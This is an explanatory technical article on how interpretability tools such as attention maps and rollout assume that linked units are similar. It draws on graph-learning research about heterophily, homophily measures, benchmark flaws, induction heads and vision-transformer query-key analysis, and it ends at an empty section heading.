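# Similarity assumptions in interpretability tools, and how they mislead when models link unlike parts

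## Attention, graphs and four meanings of similarity

Interpretability studies what happens inside trained neural networks and how to explain their outputs to people. Many of its methods measure the strength of links between parts of an input or between internal units, and present the result as a heat map, a graph or a set of groups. Readers can easily take a strong link to mean that two parts are alike, in the sense that they belong together or that one has blended into the other. Some methods build a version of this assumption into their calculations.

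Models also pass information between parts that have little in common, and the reading can fail there. Researchers who study networks of people, papers and web pages have worked for years on links between unlike things, which they call heterophily. Most of their results concern a different kind of model from the language models that interpretability research mostly studies, so part of what follows is inference from one literature to the other.

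### One transformer layer

Today's large language models are based on the transformer, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or patches of an image. It holds a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's representation, and every layer revises these vectors. Each representation has 512 numbers in the paper's base model. Stacking the representations of all tokens as rows gives a table, X.

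A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Attention runs in several parallel heads (eight in the 2017 base model), each with its own learned matrices. A single head works like this:

1. It scores every pair of tokens. The usual description is that one learned matrix turns token i into a "query", another turns token j into a "key", and the score is the dot product of the two vectors. Multiplying the two learned matrices together gives one query-key matrix, M, and the score is then x_i M x_jᵀ.
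2. It turns the scores into weights. The head divides the scores by a constant, exponentiates them and divides each by the total of its row, an operation known as softmax. The result is the attention matrix A, a table of non-negative weights in which each row sums to one. Row i gives the share of its attention that token i pays to each token.
3. It moves content. The value-output matrix W turns the representation of each attended token into what that token adds to the tokens attending to it. Token i receives the average of these contributions, weighted by row i of A.
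4. It adds the result to the old representation instead of replacing it. This path around the layer is the residual connection.

For one head, the whole attention update is therefore

X + AXW,

and with several heads the layer adds one AXW term for each. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularised this way of writing attention in interpretability, and they drew an important consequence from it. A acts across tokens, while W acts on each token's vector by itself. Where a head reads from is separable from what it moves. The query-key matrix settles the former and the value-output matrix the latter, and nothing in the architecture ties the two matrices together.

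The formula describes how a layer mixes tokens, which is only part of what the layer computes. It leaves out the feed-forward block, which applies two linear maps with a simple non-linear step between them, and the normalisation that rescales representations.

### Message passing

A graph is a set of nodes with edges between some of them. A graph neural network holds a representation for each node and updates it by message passing. *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks* (Joshi, 2025) breaks message passing into three steps. First, the network constructs a message for each of a node's neighbours from the node's representation and the neighbour's. It then aggregates the messages with an operation that ignores their order, such as a sum or a mean. Finally, it updates the node's representation using the old representation and the aggregate.

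Attention fits this description if tokens are the nodes. The message from token j to token i is the row x_jW multiplied by the attention weight, the aggregation is a sum, and the update adds the sum to x_i and applies the normalisation and the feed-forward block. Since any token can attend to any other, the graph is fully connected. *X-LogSMask* (2026) states this equivalence as a theorem for the standard encoder layer. In models that generate text, however, a mask stops each token from attending to later ones, so about half of the directed edges are missing.

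The algebra is enough to show that the two kinds of network share an update rule, but not that findings about graphs hold for transformers. A graph dataset has fixed edges, whereas a transformer computes new weights for every input, in every head and at every layer.

In *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, with one or two layers and one or two heads, to classify the nodes of seven graphs. When every node could attend to every other, the strong attention links mostly did not match the graph's real edges. Every such model had an F1 score below 4, where 100 is perfect overlap. The models were tiny and were tested on a single type of task, but the results make it hard to assume that attention links inherit the properties of the edges in the data.

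### Homophily, heterophily and heterogeneity

Homophily is the tendency of linked nodes to share a label or have similar features. Papers, for example, mostly cite other papers on their own topic. In Cora, a standard citation dataset that El and colleagues used, 81% of the edges join papers of the same class. When a paper's own words leave its topic unclear, a graph network can average in the papers it cites, which will probably help.

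Heterophily is the opposite tendency, in which linked nodes differ in label or features. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Subgraphs as Shortcuts*, give the example of telephone fraud, where scammers mostly call honest users and seldom call one another. Another example, from *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), is dating networks, where most people link to the opposite gender. In the fraud network, averaging over neighbours makes a scammer's representation look like an honest customer's. According to Luan, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook*, many researchers regard such mixing as the main reason graph networks do poorly on some datasets, although the survey classes some heterophilous datasets as benign.

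Heterogeneity is a separate property from heterophily, despite the similar name. A heterogeneous graph has several types of node or edge. A record of calls between phone users has only one type of each, but it can still be strongly heterophilous. A financial network of users, businesses and transactions is heterogeneous regardless of which nodes are connected. *When Heterophily Meets Heterogeneity* (2024) collects datasets with both properties, in which between roughly half and 98% of edges join nodes with different labels.

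A language model's tokens have no class labels, so these definitions have to be restated in terms of representations. Heterophilous mixing is then an update in which a unit takes in information mainly from units whose representations differ from its own.

### Four things that "similar" can mean

Much of the confusion comes from one word doing four jobs. Two units can be similar in any of these senses:

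- Match: the query of one scores highly against the key of the other.
- Closeness: their full representations point in nearly the same direction.
- Shared label: a person or a dataset puts them in the same class.
- Smoothing: an update makes them more alike, relative to the part they have in common. The opposite effect is sharpening.

A match depends on only part of each token's representation. In the 2017 base model, each head projects 512 numbers down to queries and keys of 64, so two tokens can differ along hundreds of directions without any effect on their score. Even within that part, tokens can match without being similar. Suppose two tokens have representations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones, is 0. If the query-key matrix has zeros on its diagonal and a 3 in each of the other two places, each token scores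 3 against the other and 0 against itself. Softmax (leaving out the scaling constant) then gives 95% of each token's attention to the other. Similar tokens can also fail to match. If the matrix instead has −3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, each token scores −3 against an identical token and 0 against the other one.

Whether the 95% attention then blends the two tokens depends on the value-output matrix:

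| Value-output matrix W | First token after the update | Second token after the update | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (passes content on unchanged) | (1.05, 0.95) | (0.95, 1.05) | above 0.99 |
| Minus the identity (reverses its sign) | (0.95, −0.95) | (−0.95, 0.95) | −1 |

The attention matrix is the same in both rows. A head can also separate tokens that start out close. Suppose two tokens at (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) attend equally to themselves and to each other, and W is again minus the identity. The head subtracts their average from each, leaving (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), which point in opposite directions. Smoothing needs no special match. If the query-key matrix is all zeros, every pair gets the same score, and an identity W still pulls the tokens towards their average.

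The formula does not include labels. Two papers on one topic may have abstracts with no words in common, so their word-count vectors have a cosine similarity of 0. Conversely, nodes with identical features can have different labels. Wang and colleagues built synthetic graphs in which all the nodes of a subgraph have identical features, then relabelled nodes so that more neighbours had different labels. On one of these graphs, they raised the share of edges between different labels from about 10% to 50%, and the accuracy of a standard graph network fell from 99% to 55%. The relabelling may also have made the labels harder for any method to predict, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about heterophily alone. Whether an update blends or separates two tokens depends on W, even when they share a label. When a graph network averages a scammer with the people the scammer calls, their representations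 converge while their labels stay different.

The two-token examples prove that none of the four senses implies another, but they don't show how often the senses diverge in trained models. There is some direct evidence that the minus sign also occurs in trained models. Elhage and colleagues found attention heads whose value-output matrices have large negative eigenvalues, meaning that along some directions the heads write back the reverse of what they read. The team took this as a hint that such heads delete information. Since these heads attend mostly to the token they are updating, they provide little evidence about links between different tokens. Cunningham and Cirone (2026) report more relevant evidence in *Contribution Weights*. In the language models they studied, the first token of a text often receives a lot of attention, while what it transmits points away from what the other tokens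 transmit.

### Faithfulness, and errors that don't show

A tool that measures one kind of similarity and reports another can therefore be wrong, and its output will look the same as a correct one. A heat map of attention weights has the same form whether the head is blending tokens or making them less alike. One has to check the map against the head's computation to know which it is doing.

That check concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it. They also argue that human raters can't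 measure faithfulness, since anyone who knew how the model reasoned wouldn't need the explanation. Explanations that pair like with like tend to look sensible, so people checking them by eye would probably miss the unfaithful ones.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree, since every explanation simplifies, and Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful one will probably never exist. How faithful an explanation appears also depends on the test. One common test deletes the features that an explanation ranks highest and records how far the model's score falls. Another keeps only those features and checks whether the score holds up. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A claim that one method is more faithful than another therefore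 means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

### What attention rollout does and does not assume

Attention rollout multiplies attention matrices across layers to estimate how much each input token reaches each later position. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) model a layer as X + AX and then rescale the weights. Compared with X + AXW, this replaces the value-output matrix W with the identity. Rollout therefore assumes that every link carries the same kind of content, with a positive sign. It does not assume that linked tokens are alike, because it never compares their representations.

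For the pair of tokens in the table, rollout gives each token a mixture of about 52% itself and 48% the other. This is right, up to overall scale, when W is the identity. When W is minus the identity, rollout gives the same mixture, even though the update makes the tokens point in opposite directions. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, works through the limiting case, in which each token attends only to the other. Rollout's matrix then has two identical rows, as if the layer had erased every difference between the tokens. Rola states that such results cover only the token-mixing pattern, not the output projection, the feed-forward block or the normalisation.

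The assumption is safest when tokens are alike, and a formula from Cunningham and Cirone helps explain why. They measure an attended token's contribution to a head's output as the product of three factors: its attention weight, the length of its transmitted vector relative to the output, and the cosine between that vector and the output. If all the attended tokens have the same representation, they all transmit the same vector, and the output equals that vector. The last two factors are then both 1, so the contribution equals the attention weight. Once the tokens differ, the length ratio can take any positive value and the cosine can be negative. Even for identical tokens, the formula doesn't check the output's sign relative to the residual connection. A head that writes the reverse of what it reads would cancel the tokens' representations, but rollout would count its links as ordinary positive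 transfers.

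## How graph researchers measure links between unlike nodes

In graph benchmarks, every node has a label, so researchers can count how often links join nodes with different labels. This count is harder to interpret than it sounds, and it is a poor guide to whether the links carry useful information.

### Measures of homophily

Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, compare the measures in common use. The simplest is edge homophily, the share of edges that join nodes with the same label:

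h_edge = (edges joining nodes with the same label) / (all edges)

Node homophily takes the same share among each node's neighbours, then averages over all n nodes:

h_node = (1/n) Σ_v (neighbours of v that share v's label) / (neighbours of v)

The two can differ because a node with hundreds of edges weighs heavily in the first and counts only once in the second.

Both measures depend on the number and sizes of the classes. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures*, imagine two graphs in which any two nodes have a 50% chance of an edge, whatever their labels, so neither graph tends towards homophily or heterophily. In one graph, the two classes are equally large and the expected edge homophily is 0.5. In the other, 98% of the nodes belong to one class and it is 0.96. Similarly, 97% of the users in Questions, a dataset from a question-and-answer site, have the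 same label, and its edge homophily looks high at 0.84.

Adjusted homophily subtracts the share of same-label edges that chance alone would produce:

h_adj = (h_edge − e) / (1 − e), where e = Σ_k (D_k / 2|E|)²

Here |E| is the number of edges, and D_k is the number of edge ends at nodes of class k. A random edge end belongs to class k with probability D_k / (2|E|), and e is the expected edge homophily if the ends were paired at random. Adjusted homophily is 1 if every edge joins nodes with the same label and close to 0 if the edges are independent of the labels. It is 0.02 for the Questions dataset.

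Platonov and colleagues recommend this measure over the others, but it can give different scores to completely heterophilous graphs, which should all score the same. Mironov and Prokhorenkova point out that a triangle whose three nodes all have different labels scores −0.50, while the four-node equivalent scores −0.33. Their alternative, unbiased homophily, gives −1 to completely heterophilous graphs, 0 to random ones and 1 to completely homophilous ones, apart from some rare special cases.

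They also prove that no measure can have all the properties they want if the graph is directed. Attention is directed, since one token can attend to another without the reverse being true. Their theorem concerns graphs in general, but applied to attention, it implies that no homophily score for an attention matrix could have all those properties, even if someone labelled every token.

### Label informativeness

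If every edge in a two-class graph joins one class to the other, edge homophily and node homophily are both 0. Each edge has one end in each class, so e = (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 1/2, and adjusted homophily is (0 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/2) = −1. The graph is as heterophilous as possible, yet the label of a single neighbour determines a node's own label, because the two must differ.

Platonov and colleagues introduced label informativeness (LI) to capture this. Pick an edge at random and call the labels at its two ends y and y′. Then

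LI = (H(y) − H(y | y′)) / H(y)

H(y) is the entropy of y, the initial uncertainty about the node's label, and H(y | y′) is the uncertainty that remains once y′ is known. LI is 1 if the neighbour's label determines the node's label and 0 if it gives no information about it. In the two-class example, the initial uncertainty is one bit and none remains once the neighbour's label is known, so LI is 1 even though the linked nodes are unlike.

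With more than two classes, graphs can be equally heterophilous and differ a lot in LI. The formulas give these values for four classes with the same number of edge ends each:

| Where the links of each class go | Edge homophily | Adjusted homophily | LI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to its own class | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All to one partner class | 0 | −0.33 | 1 |
| Equally to the three other classes | 0 | −0.33 | 0.21 |
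| Equally to all four classes | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

No measure of homophily in the table separates the second row from the third.

To test whether homophily or label informativeness (LI) is more closely related to a graph network's accuracy, Platonov and colleagues generated graphs with four classes and many combinations of the two properties. They then trained four kinds of network on these graphs, with more than 20,000 runs for each kind. For GraphSAGE, a standard network that processes a node's own representation separately from the average of its neighbours, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.93 with LI and 0.05 with adjusted homophily. For the other three networks, the correlations were about 0.77 with LI and 0.17 to 0.19 with adjusted homophily.

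These graphs were synthetic, and most real heterophilous datasets have an LI close to 0, so there is much less evidence about natural graphs with informative heterophily. LI also measures one edge at a time, so it can understate how well a whole neighbourhood predicts a node's class. In the third row of the table, a node with ten randomly drawn neighbours will have all three other classes among them about 95% of the time, and the missing class is then the node's own.

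### When averaging over unlike neighbours works

The graph convolutional network (GCN) is the simplest standard design. Each layer averages the representations of a node's neighbours, and often the node's own, then multiplies the result by a learned matrix. Neighbours from other classes can corrupt the average. Ma, Shah and colleagues argue in *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (2021) that this is harmless if it affects all nodes of a class in the same way.

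Their simplest example is the two-class graph above, with a feature of 0 for every node in one class and 1 for every node in the other. Averaging once over neighbours swaps the two values. The classes are still perfectly separate, and a classifier trained on the averages only has to learn the swap.

They then prove a more general result. If each class has a fixed distribution of features and a fixed distribution of neighbours' labels, all nodes of a class have the same expected representation after averaging. The chance that a node's representation will be far from this expected value shrinks exponentially with the number of neighbours. For a classifier to succeed, the expected representations of different classes must also be far apart, which requires the classes to have distinguishable neighbourhoods but not homophilous ones.

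For two classes the condition is quite simple. Let p be the probability of an edge between two nodes of the same class, and q the probability for two nodes of different classes. Averaging has two effects:

- It moves the means of the two classes closer together, by a factor of |p − q| / (p + q), because each average contains some nodes of the other class.
- It reduces the random scatter around each mean, by a factor of √d for a node with d neighbours.

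Averaging makes errors less likely when the second effect outweighs the first, which happens when

d > (p + q)² / (p − q)²

Swapping p and q leaves the threshold unchanged. If nine in ten edges stay within a class, or nine in ten cross between classes, the threshold is about 1.6 and two neighbours are enough. At six in ten, it rises to 25. When p equals q, the neighbourhoods of the two classes look the same, so averaging can't help a node however many neighbours it has. Averaging therefore helps least when edges are evenly mixed, not when most of them cross between classes.

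The theorem leaves out the non-linear steps of a network and assumes that the average replaces the old representation. A transformer adds to the old representation instead, which changes the result for the two-class example. X + AX gives 0 + 1 = 1 for the first class and 1 + 0 = 1 for the second, so the classes become identical. X − AX gives −1 and 1, which moves them further apart. The theorem therefore can't be applied to attention layers without knowing something about the value-output matrix.

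Ma and colleagues also tested the idea on modified versions of Cora, a strongly homophilous citation dataset. They assigned each of the seven classes two other classes as partners and added edges between nodes in partner classes. Accuracy fell at first as the new edges obscured the original pattern, then rose as the new pattern became dominant. After they added about 24,000 edges to the original 5,278, edge homophily was down to 0.25 and the GCN's accuracy reached 86%, higher than on the unmodified graph. When they placed more of the added edges at random, accuracy at the same homophily was lower.

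The experiment shows that a GCN can exploit heterophily, but not that heterophily in real graphs is very useful to it. The team used the true labels to decide where to put the edges, so the edges contained information about the labels. In Actor, a real dataset that links actors who appear on the same Wikipedia pages, nodes of different classes have almost the same mix of neighbours. On that dataset, the GCN did worse than a network that ignored the edges.

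### Flawed benchmarks

Much of the early evidence that heterophily needs special methods came from six datasets that one research group prepared in 2020. Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin contain web pages from university computer science departments, Chameleon and Squirrel contain Wikipedia articles labeled by monthly traffic, and the sixth dataset is Actor. In *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023) found serious problems with five of the six.

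The three university datasets have between 183 and 251 nodes, so results vary widely from run to run. One class in Texas has a single member. Duplicates are a more serious problem in Chameleon and Squirrel, where 1,387 of 2,277 nodes and 2,978 of 5,201 nodes, respectively, appear to be duplicates. One group in Squirrel has 48 nodes with the same 15 neighbours and the same traffic figure. When some members of such a group are in the training data and others are in the test data, a network can classify the test nodes by matching neighbourhoods. GraphSAGE classified 75% of the duplicates in Chameleon correctly, but only 46% of the other nodes.

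Removing the duplicates changed which methods looked best. FSGNN, a model designed for heterophily, had come first on both datasets. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 41% on Chameleon and from 69% to 36% on Squirrel, where it dropped to tenth place. The duplicates also affect the evidence for the GCN. Ma and colleagues based their case for it partly on its accuracy of 68% on Chameleon and 54% on Squirrel, which they measured with the duplicates included. Their theorem and the experiments on Cora don't depend on those scores.

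Besides Questions, Platonov and colleagues offered four other new datasets: Amazon-Ratings (products that customers often buy together), Tolokers (workers on a crowdsourcing platform), Minesweeper (a synthetic grid based on the game) and Roman-Empire. Roman-Empire is the closest to language. Its nodes are the 22,662 words of Wikipedia's article on the Roman Empire, its edges join words that are consecutive or syntactically linked, and its labels are the words' syntactic roles. Only 5% of the edges join words with the same role, and LI is 0.11, the highest of the five. Grammatical links between words are strongly heterophilous in this sense, but a language model's attention links need not follow them.

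On the new datasets, standard networks took 13 of the 15 top-three places. Some of the specialised models did worse than a network with no access to the edges. The team concluded that recent progress on heterophily had been "largely illusionary". But keeping a node's own representation separate from those of its neighbours, an idea from the specialised literature, usually improved the standard networks.

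### Tuned standard networks

The gap grew when Luo, Shi and Wu (2024), in *Classic GNNs are Strong Baselines*, tuned the standard networks more thoroughly. The table compares their GCN with the 2023 results. Scores are accuracy in percent, except on Minesweeper and Questions, where they are ROC AUC and random guessing scores 50. Squirrel and Chameleon are the versions with duplicates removed.

| Dataset | GCN, 2023 | Best specialised model, 2023 | Tuned GCN, 2024 |
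|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-Empire | 73.7 | 79.9 | 91.3 |
| Amazon-Ratings | 48.7 | 52.7 | 53.8 |
| Minesweeper | 89.8 | 90.9 | 97.9 |
| Questions | 76.1 | 78.9 | 79.0 |
| Squirrel | 39.5 | 41.1 | 45.0 |
| Chameleon | 40.9 | 41.9 | 46.3 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the specialised models, because Luo and colleagues took those models' scores from earlier work instead of retuning the models. The results still rule out the claim that standard networks can't handle these graphs.

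Most of the improvement on Roman-Empire depends on residual connections. Without them, the tuned GCN's accuracy falls from 91% to 75%. The 2023 GCN also had skip connections, so their form may matter more than their presence. Luo and colleagues multiply a node's own representation by one learned matrix and its neighbours' average by another, so the network can learn to subtract that average as easily as add it. The two-class example requires subtraction. Their ablation doesn't test this explanation directly.

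Reported scores for nominally the same network still vary widely. *Making Classic GNNs Strong Baselines Across Varying Homophily* (2024, presented at NeurIPS 2025) reports 36% for a plain GCN on Roman-Empire, far below the 62% it reports for a network that ignores the edges. Readers would conclude that heterophily ruins graph convolution if they saw only this result, and that it hardly matters if they saw only the 91%.

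Some researchers still use the old datasets. *Beyond Fixed Depth* (2025) tests its method on Texas, Cornell, Wisconsin, Squirrel and Chameleon. *Learning the Graph and the Embedding Together* (2026) lists Squirrel and Chameleon at their original sizes, which include duplicates. Broader alternatives exist, such as the 14 industrial datasets in *GraphLand* (Bazhenov et al., 2024). On some of them, decision trees with added graph features are very strong competitors to graph networks.

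Even a clean dataset can give misleading comparisons if the test nodes are unusually homophilous. In *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal*, Jami, Altstidl and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and redrew the split between training and test nodes. The homophily of the test nodes explained between 2% and 29% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and model. They propose splits that balance homophily as well as class. These splits gave the most stable results on 13 of 15 datasets.

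A graph network can misclassify heterophilous nodes even when its representations still hold the information needed to classify them after mixing. In *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*, Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026) evaluated six networks on five datasets and found that homophilous nodes tend to be easier to classify, even where they are the minority. But retraining only the last part of the network, in some cases a single linear layer, often recovered information about the heterophilous nodes that the original classifier had failed to use.

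### Compatibility matrices

A single number can't describe which classes link to which. Researchers record that in a compatibility matrix, which *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* defines as

H_ij = (edges from class i to class j) / (all edges from class i)

Each row sums to one and gives the mix of neighbours for one class. The diagonal entries give each class's homophily. In an online purchasing network, for example, fraudsters may link mainly to accomplices and honest users, while another class links mostly to itself. The rows are the neighbourhood distributions in the theorem of Ma and colleagues, so their condition for success is, in effect, that the rows differ. In the two-class example, the rows are (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are as different as they can be.

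*Revisiting the Message Passing in Heterophilous Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Bei and colleagues, 2024) uses the compatibility matrix to explain why specialised networks work. These networks redefine which nodes count as neighbours, weight neighbours differently or combine several neighbourhoods. The paper argues that these changes all make the rows of the matrix easier to tell apart. It demonstrates this for two networks and argues for the rest by analogy, so the general claim is still partly a conjecture. The later version, *Understanding and Enhancing Message Passing on Heterophilic Graphs via Compatibility Matrix* (Zheng, Bei and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), calls the distinctness of the rows "compatibility matrix discriminability" and says more cautiously that the success of these networks "may be credited" to increasing it.

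In practice, a node with only two or three neighbours gives a small, noisy sample of its class's row. The team's own network, CMGNN, is designed to compensate for this. It first estimates the matrix from the known labels and its own predictions, giving less weight to uncertain predictions and to nodes with few neighbours. It then gives every node one artificial neighbour per class, which represents the average member of that class, and weights these neighbours by the row expected for that node. An extra term in training pushes the rows apart.

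The 2025 version reports that CMGNN compares well with 20 other methods on 13 datasets. The 2024 version, with 10 datasets and 13 competitors, includes an ablation that helps show where the gains come from. Removing both the artificial neighbours and the extra training term lowered accuracy on Chameleon from 45.7% to 41.1%, but on Roman-Empire only from 84.4% to 83.5%. In the same table, an ordinary GCN scored 38.6% on Roman-Empire. Luo and colleagues got 91% from a tuned GCN, though on different splits, so CMGNN's lead over standard networks on that dataset probably reflects tuning more than the compatibility matrix.

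Zheng and colleagues computed their matrices from the labels and edges of graph datasets. One could build the equivalent for a transformer by labelling tokens, say by part of speech, and summing the attention from each class to every other. The result would show whether a head attends mainly to unlike tokens and how predictable its targets are, but not what it does with their content.

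## How queries and keys match unlike tokens

A transformer head's query-key matrix, M, helps determine which tokens the head attends to. M gives higher scores to learned pairings of properties, and the paired properties don't have to be similar.

### The score as a sum of learned pairings

Token i's score against token j, x_i M x_jᵀ, is a bilinear form: it is linear in each of the two representations while the other stays fixed. In terms of individual coordinates,

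x_i M x_jᵀ = Σ_a Σ_b x_i[a] · M[a, b] · x_j[b]

The entry M[a, b] determines how much the score rises when the attending token has property a and the attended token has property b. If M were the identity matrix, the score would be the ordinary dot product, which is higher when the tokens share properties. But training can put any number in any entry. A large positive entry off the diagonal raises the score when the tokens have two different properties, and a negative entry on the diagonal lowers the score when they share one.

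Single coordinates rarely correspond to anything people would recognise, so researchers often rewrite M with a singular value decomposition. This splits the score into a sum over pairs of directions:

x_i M x_jᵀ = Σ_n σ_n (x_i · u_n)(x_j · v_n)

Here u_n is a direction on the query side, v_n is its partner on the key side, and σ_n is the strength of the pairing. A head that projects down to 64 numbers has at most 64 such pairs. The two directions in a pair can form any angle. If they coincide, the pair raises the attention score between tokens that both have a lot of the same property. If they are perpendicular, it links two unrelated properties, and if they are opposite, it raises the score between tokens that differ in the property.

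### Induction heads

Induction heads are the best-known example of a match between unlike tokens. They continue repeated sequences: in "A B … A", the head attends from the second A to B, which makes the model more likely to predict B next. This takes two steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity into a separate part of the representation. B's representation then records that the token before it was A.
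2. The induction head's query-key matrix pairs "this token is A" on the query side with "the token before me was A" on the key side, and does the same for every other token.

A small example shows how far this can depart from likeness. Take the sequence A B C A and give each token six coordinates, three for its own identity and three for the identity of the token before it. Suppose that M has a 5 wherever an identity on the query side meets the same previous identity on the key side, and zeros elsewhere. The second A then attends as follows (leaving out the scaling constant):

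| Attended token | Cosine similarity with the second A | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.71 | 0 | 0.7% |
| B | 0 | 5 | 98% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Second A itself | 1 | 0 | 0.7% |

The head barely attends to the most similar tokens. In one sense it still matches like with like, because both representations record A. But they record it in different parts, and cosine similarity only compares corresponding parts.

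Induction in a large model is messier. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". They describe representations using features, learned directions that tend to have a recognisable meaning. The heads that copy "Aunt" onto the "Sally" token match "first name" features on the query side with "title preceding name" features on the key side. Later heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", partly because "Sally" is a name and partly because it is an aunt's name.

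The team then suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features of the "Sally" token in a small group of important heads, but only where the heads computed their scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is direct causal evidence about the pairing, although it comes from a single prompt.

An attention head's score can also mix like and unlike pairings. When "Aunt Mary" appears after an earlier "Aunt Mary Sue", "Mary" features on the query side match "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side, while "name of aunt or uncle" features on both sides match each other. Kamath and colleagues found little interaction across the two pairings.

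### Grouping and context in vision transformers

The broadest evidence on whether attention links similar tokens comes from vision transformers, whose tokens are patches of an image. Many researchers think attention in these models groups similar patches into objects. In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) tested this on 16 models from six families: the original ViT, DeiT, CLIP, DINO, SimMIM and I-JEPA.

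In one study, researchers used 2,001 images that each show a group of similar objects and one that doesn't belong. In each image, they chose a patch on the odd object and a patch on one of the others. They then measured the share of each patch's attention that went to its own kind of object, to the other kind and to the background, averaged over heads and images. In most of the models, attention to the same kind of object dominated in the early layers, while attention to the other kind or the background grew in later layers.

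The share of attention that stays within one kind of object is similar to node homophily, with objects as labels and attention weights as edges, so it also depends on class sizes. If the background fills most of an image, a head that spreads its attention evenly will give most of it to the background. Some of the late shift could therefore reflect more diffuse attention rather than a preference for context.

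The team's other main test doesn't have this problem, because it uses the weights alone. They decomposed each head's query-key matrix into pairs of directions, took the cosine between the two directions in each pair and averaged the cosines, weighting each by its σ. The average was high in early layers and tended to fall with depth, reaching zero in the middle layers of some models. The last few layers depended on the model:

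| Model | Training objective | Average cosine in the last few layers |
|---|---|---|
| Most classification models | Predict the image's label | Stays low or falls |
| SimMIM, pretrained | Reconstruct the pixels of masked patches | Rises |
| SimMIM, fine-tuned | Predict the image's label, after pretraining | Falls |
| DINO | Self-supervised, without labels | Rises |
| DeiT | Learn from a teacher network | Rises |
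| Huge ViTs | Various | Rises |
| I-JEPA encoder | Predict the representations of missing parts | Doesn't rise |

Pan and colleagues suggest that reconstructing patches requires consistency between tokens, whereas classification requires information from different parts of a scene. SimMIM supports this best, because fine-tuning it on classification removed the late rise. I-JEPA is a harder case because its encoder behaves like a classifier despite its self-supervised training. However, the average cosine is high throughout its predictor, a separate transformer that the researchers think may reflect the training objective more directly.

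An average of zero is ambiguous because it can mean either that every pair joins unrelated properties or that pairs rewarding likeness cancel out pairs rewarding difference. The sum of σ_n(u_n · v_n) over all pairs is the trace of M, the sum of its diagonal entries, so the average equals the trace divided by the sum of the σ values. The matrix with zeros on its diagonal and 3s elsewhere, which made two perpendicular tokens attend to each other, therefore has an average of zero.

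For each pair of directions, the team found the highest-scoring images and marked the regions that matched each direction. In DINO, they found pairs in which an animal's face attends to its eyes, nose and mouth, a fish attends to the person holding it, and a kettle attends to its background. In early layers, the directions more often represented colours and textures. Because these examples were selected from images that maximise the score, they show what a pair can do but don't establish how it typically behaves. In a more systematic test on ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with labelled objects, the two directions of a pair picked out the same object more often in early layers than in late ones, though the models varied considerably.

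In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) found a similar order of events in models they fine-tuned to compare objects. The simpler task was to judge whether two objects had the same shape and colour. The harder one was to judge whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, so two mismatched pairs counted as "same". For each layer, the researchers tracked the largest share of attention that any head sent from an object's patches to each target.

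In a CLIP model, attention within objects peaked at layer 3. Attention to the other object in a pair peaked at layer 6 in the simpler task and layer 5 in the harder one. In the harder task, attention between pairs peaked after that. After layer 6, nearly all the attention from object patches went to the background. The researchers suspect that the model had moved its processing into background patches that it used for storage, so attention to the background doesn't necessarily mean that the scenery is relevant.

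They call the early part of this sequence the perceptual stage and the later part the relational stage. DINOv2 and a model pretrained on ImageNet also had both stages. A model trained from scratch on the simpler task and a DINO model trained on the harder one showed no clear transition, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. Because the two objects in a comparison can be identical, attention between objects is evidence of links across a boundary, but not necessarily between unlike representations.

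The representations also still encode grouping when attention goes elsewhere. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell whether two patches belong to the same object. The best probe had a bilinear form like that of an attention score. On DINOv2-Large it reached 90.2% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". Accuracy was 84.2% on a supervised model and 82.9% on CLIP, but only 76.3% on MAE, which learns by filling in masked patches. Li and colleagues also report that the same-object signal guides attention and that removing it harms performance.

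The signal was strongest about four-fifths of the way through DINOv2-Large, so deep layers can represent which patches belong together even if their heads often attend across objects. One conjecture is that a head may need information about where an object ends to attend to something outside it.

### Class tokens and patches

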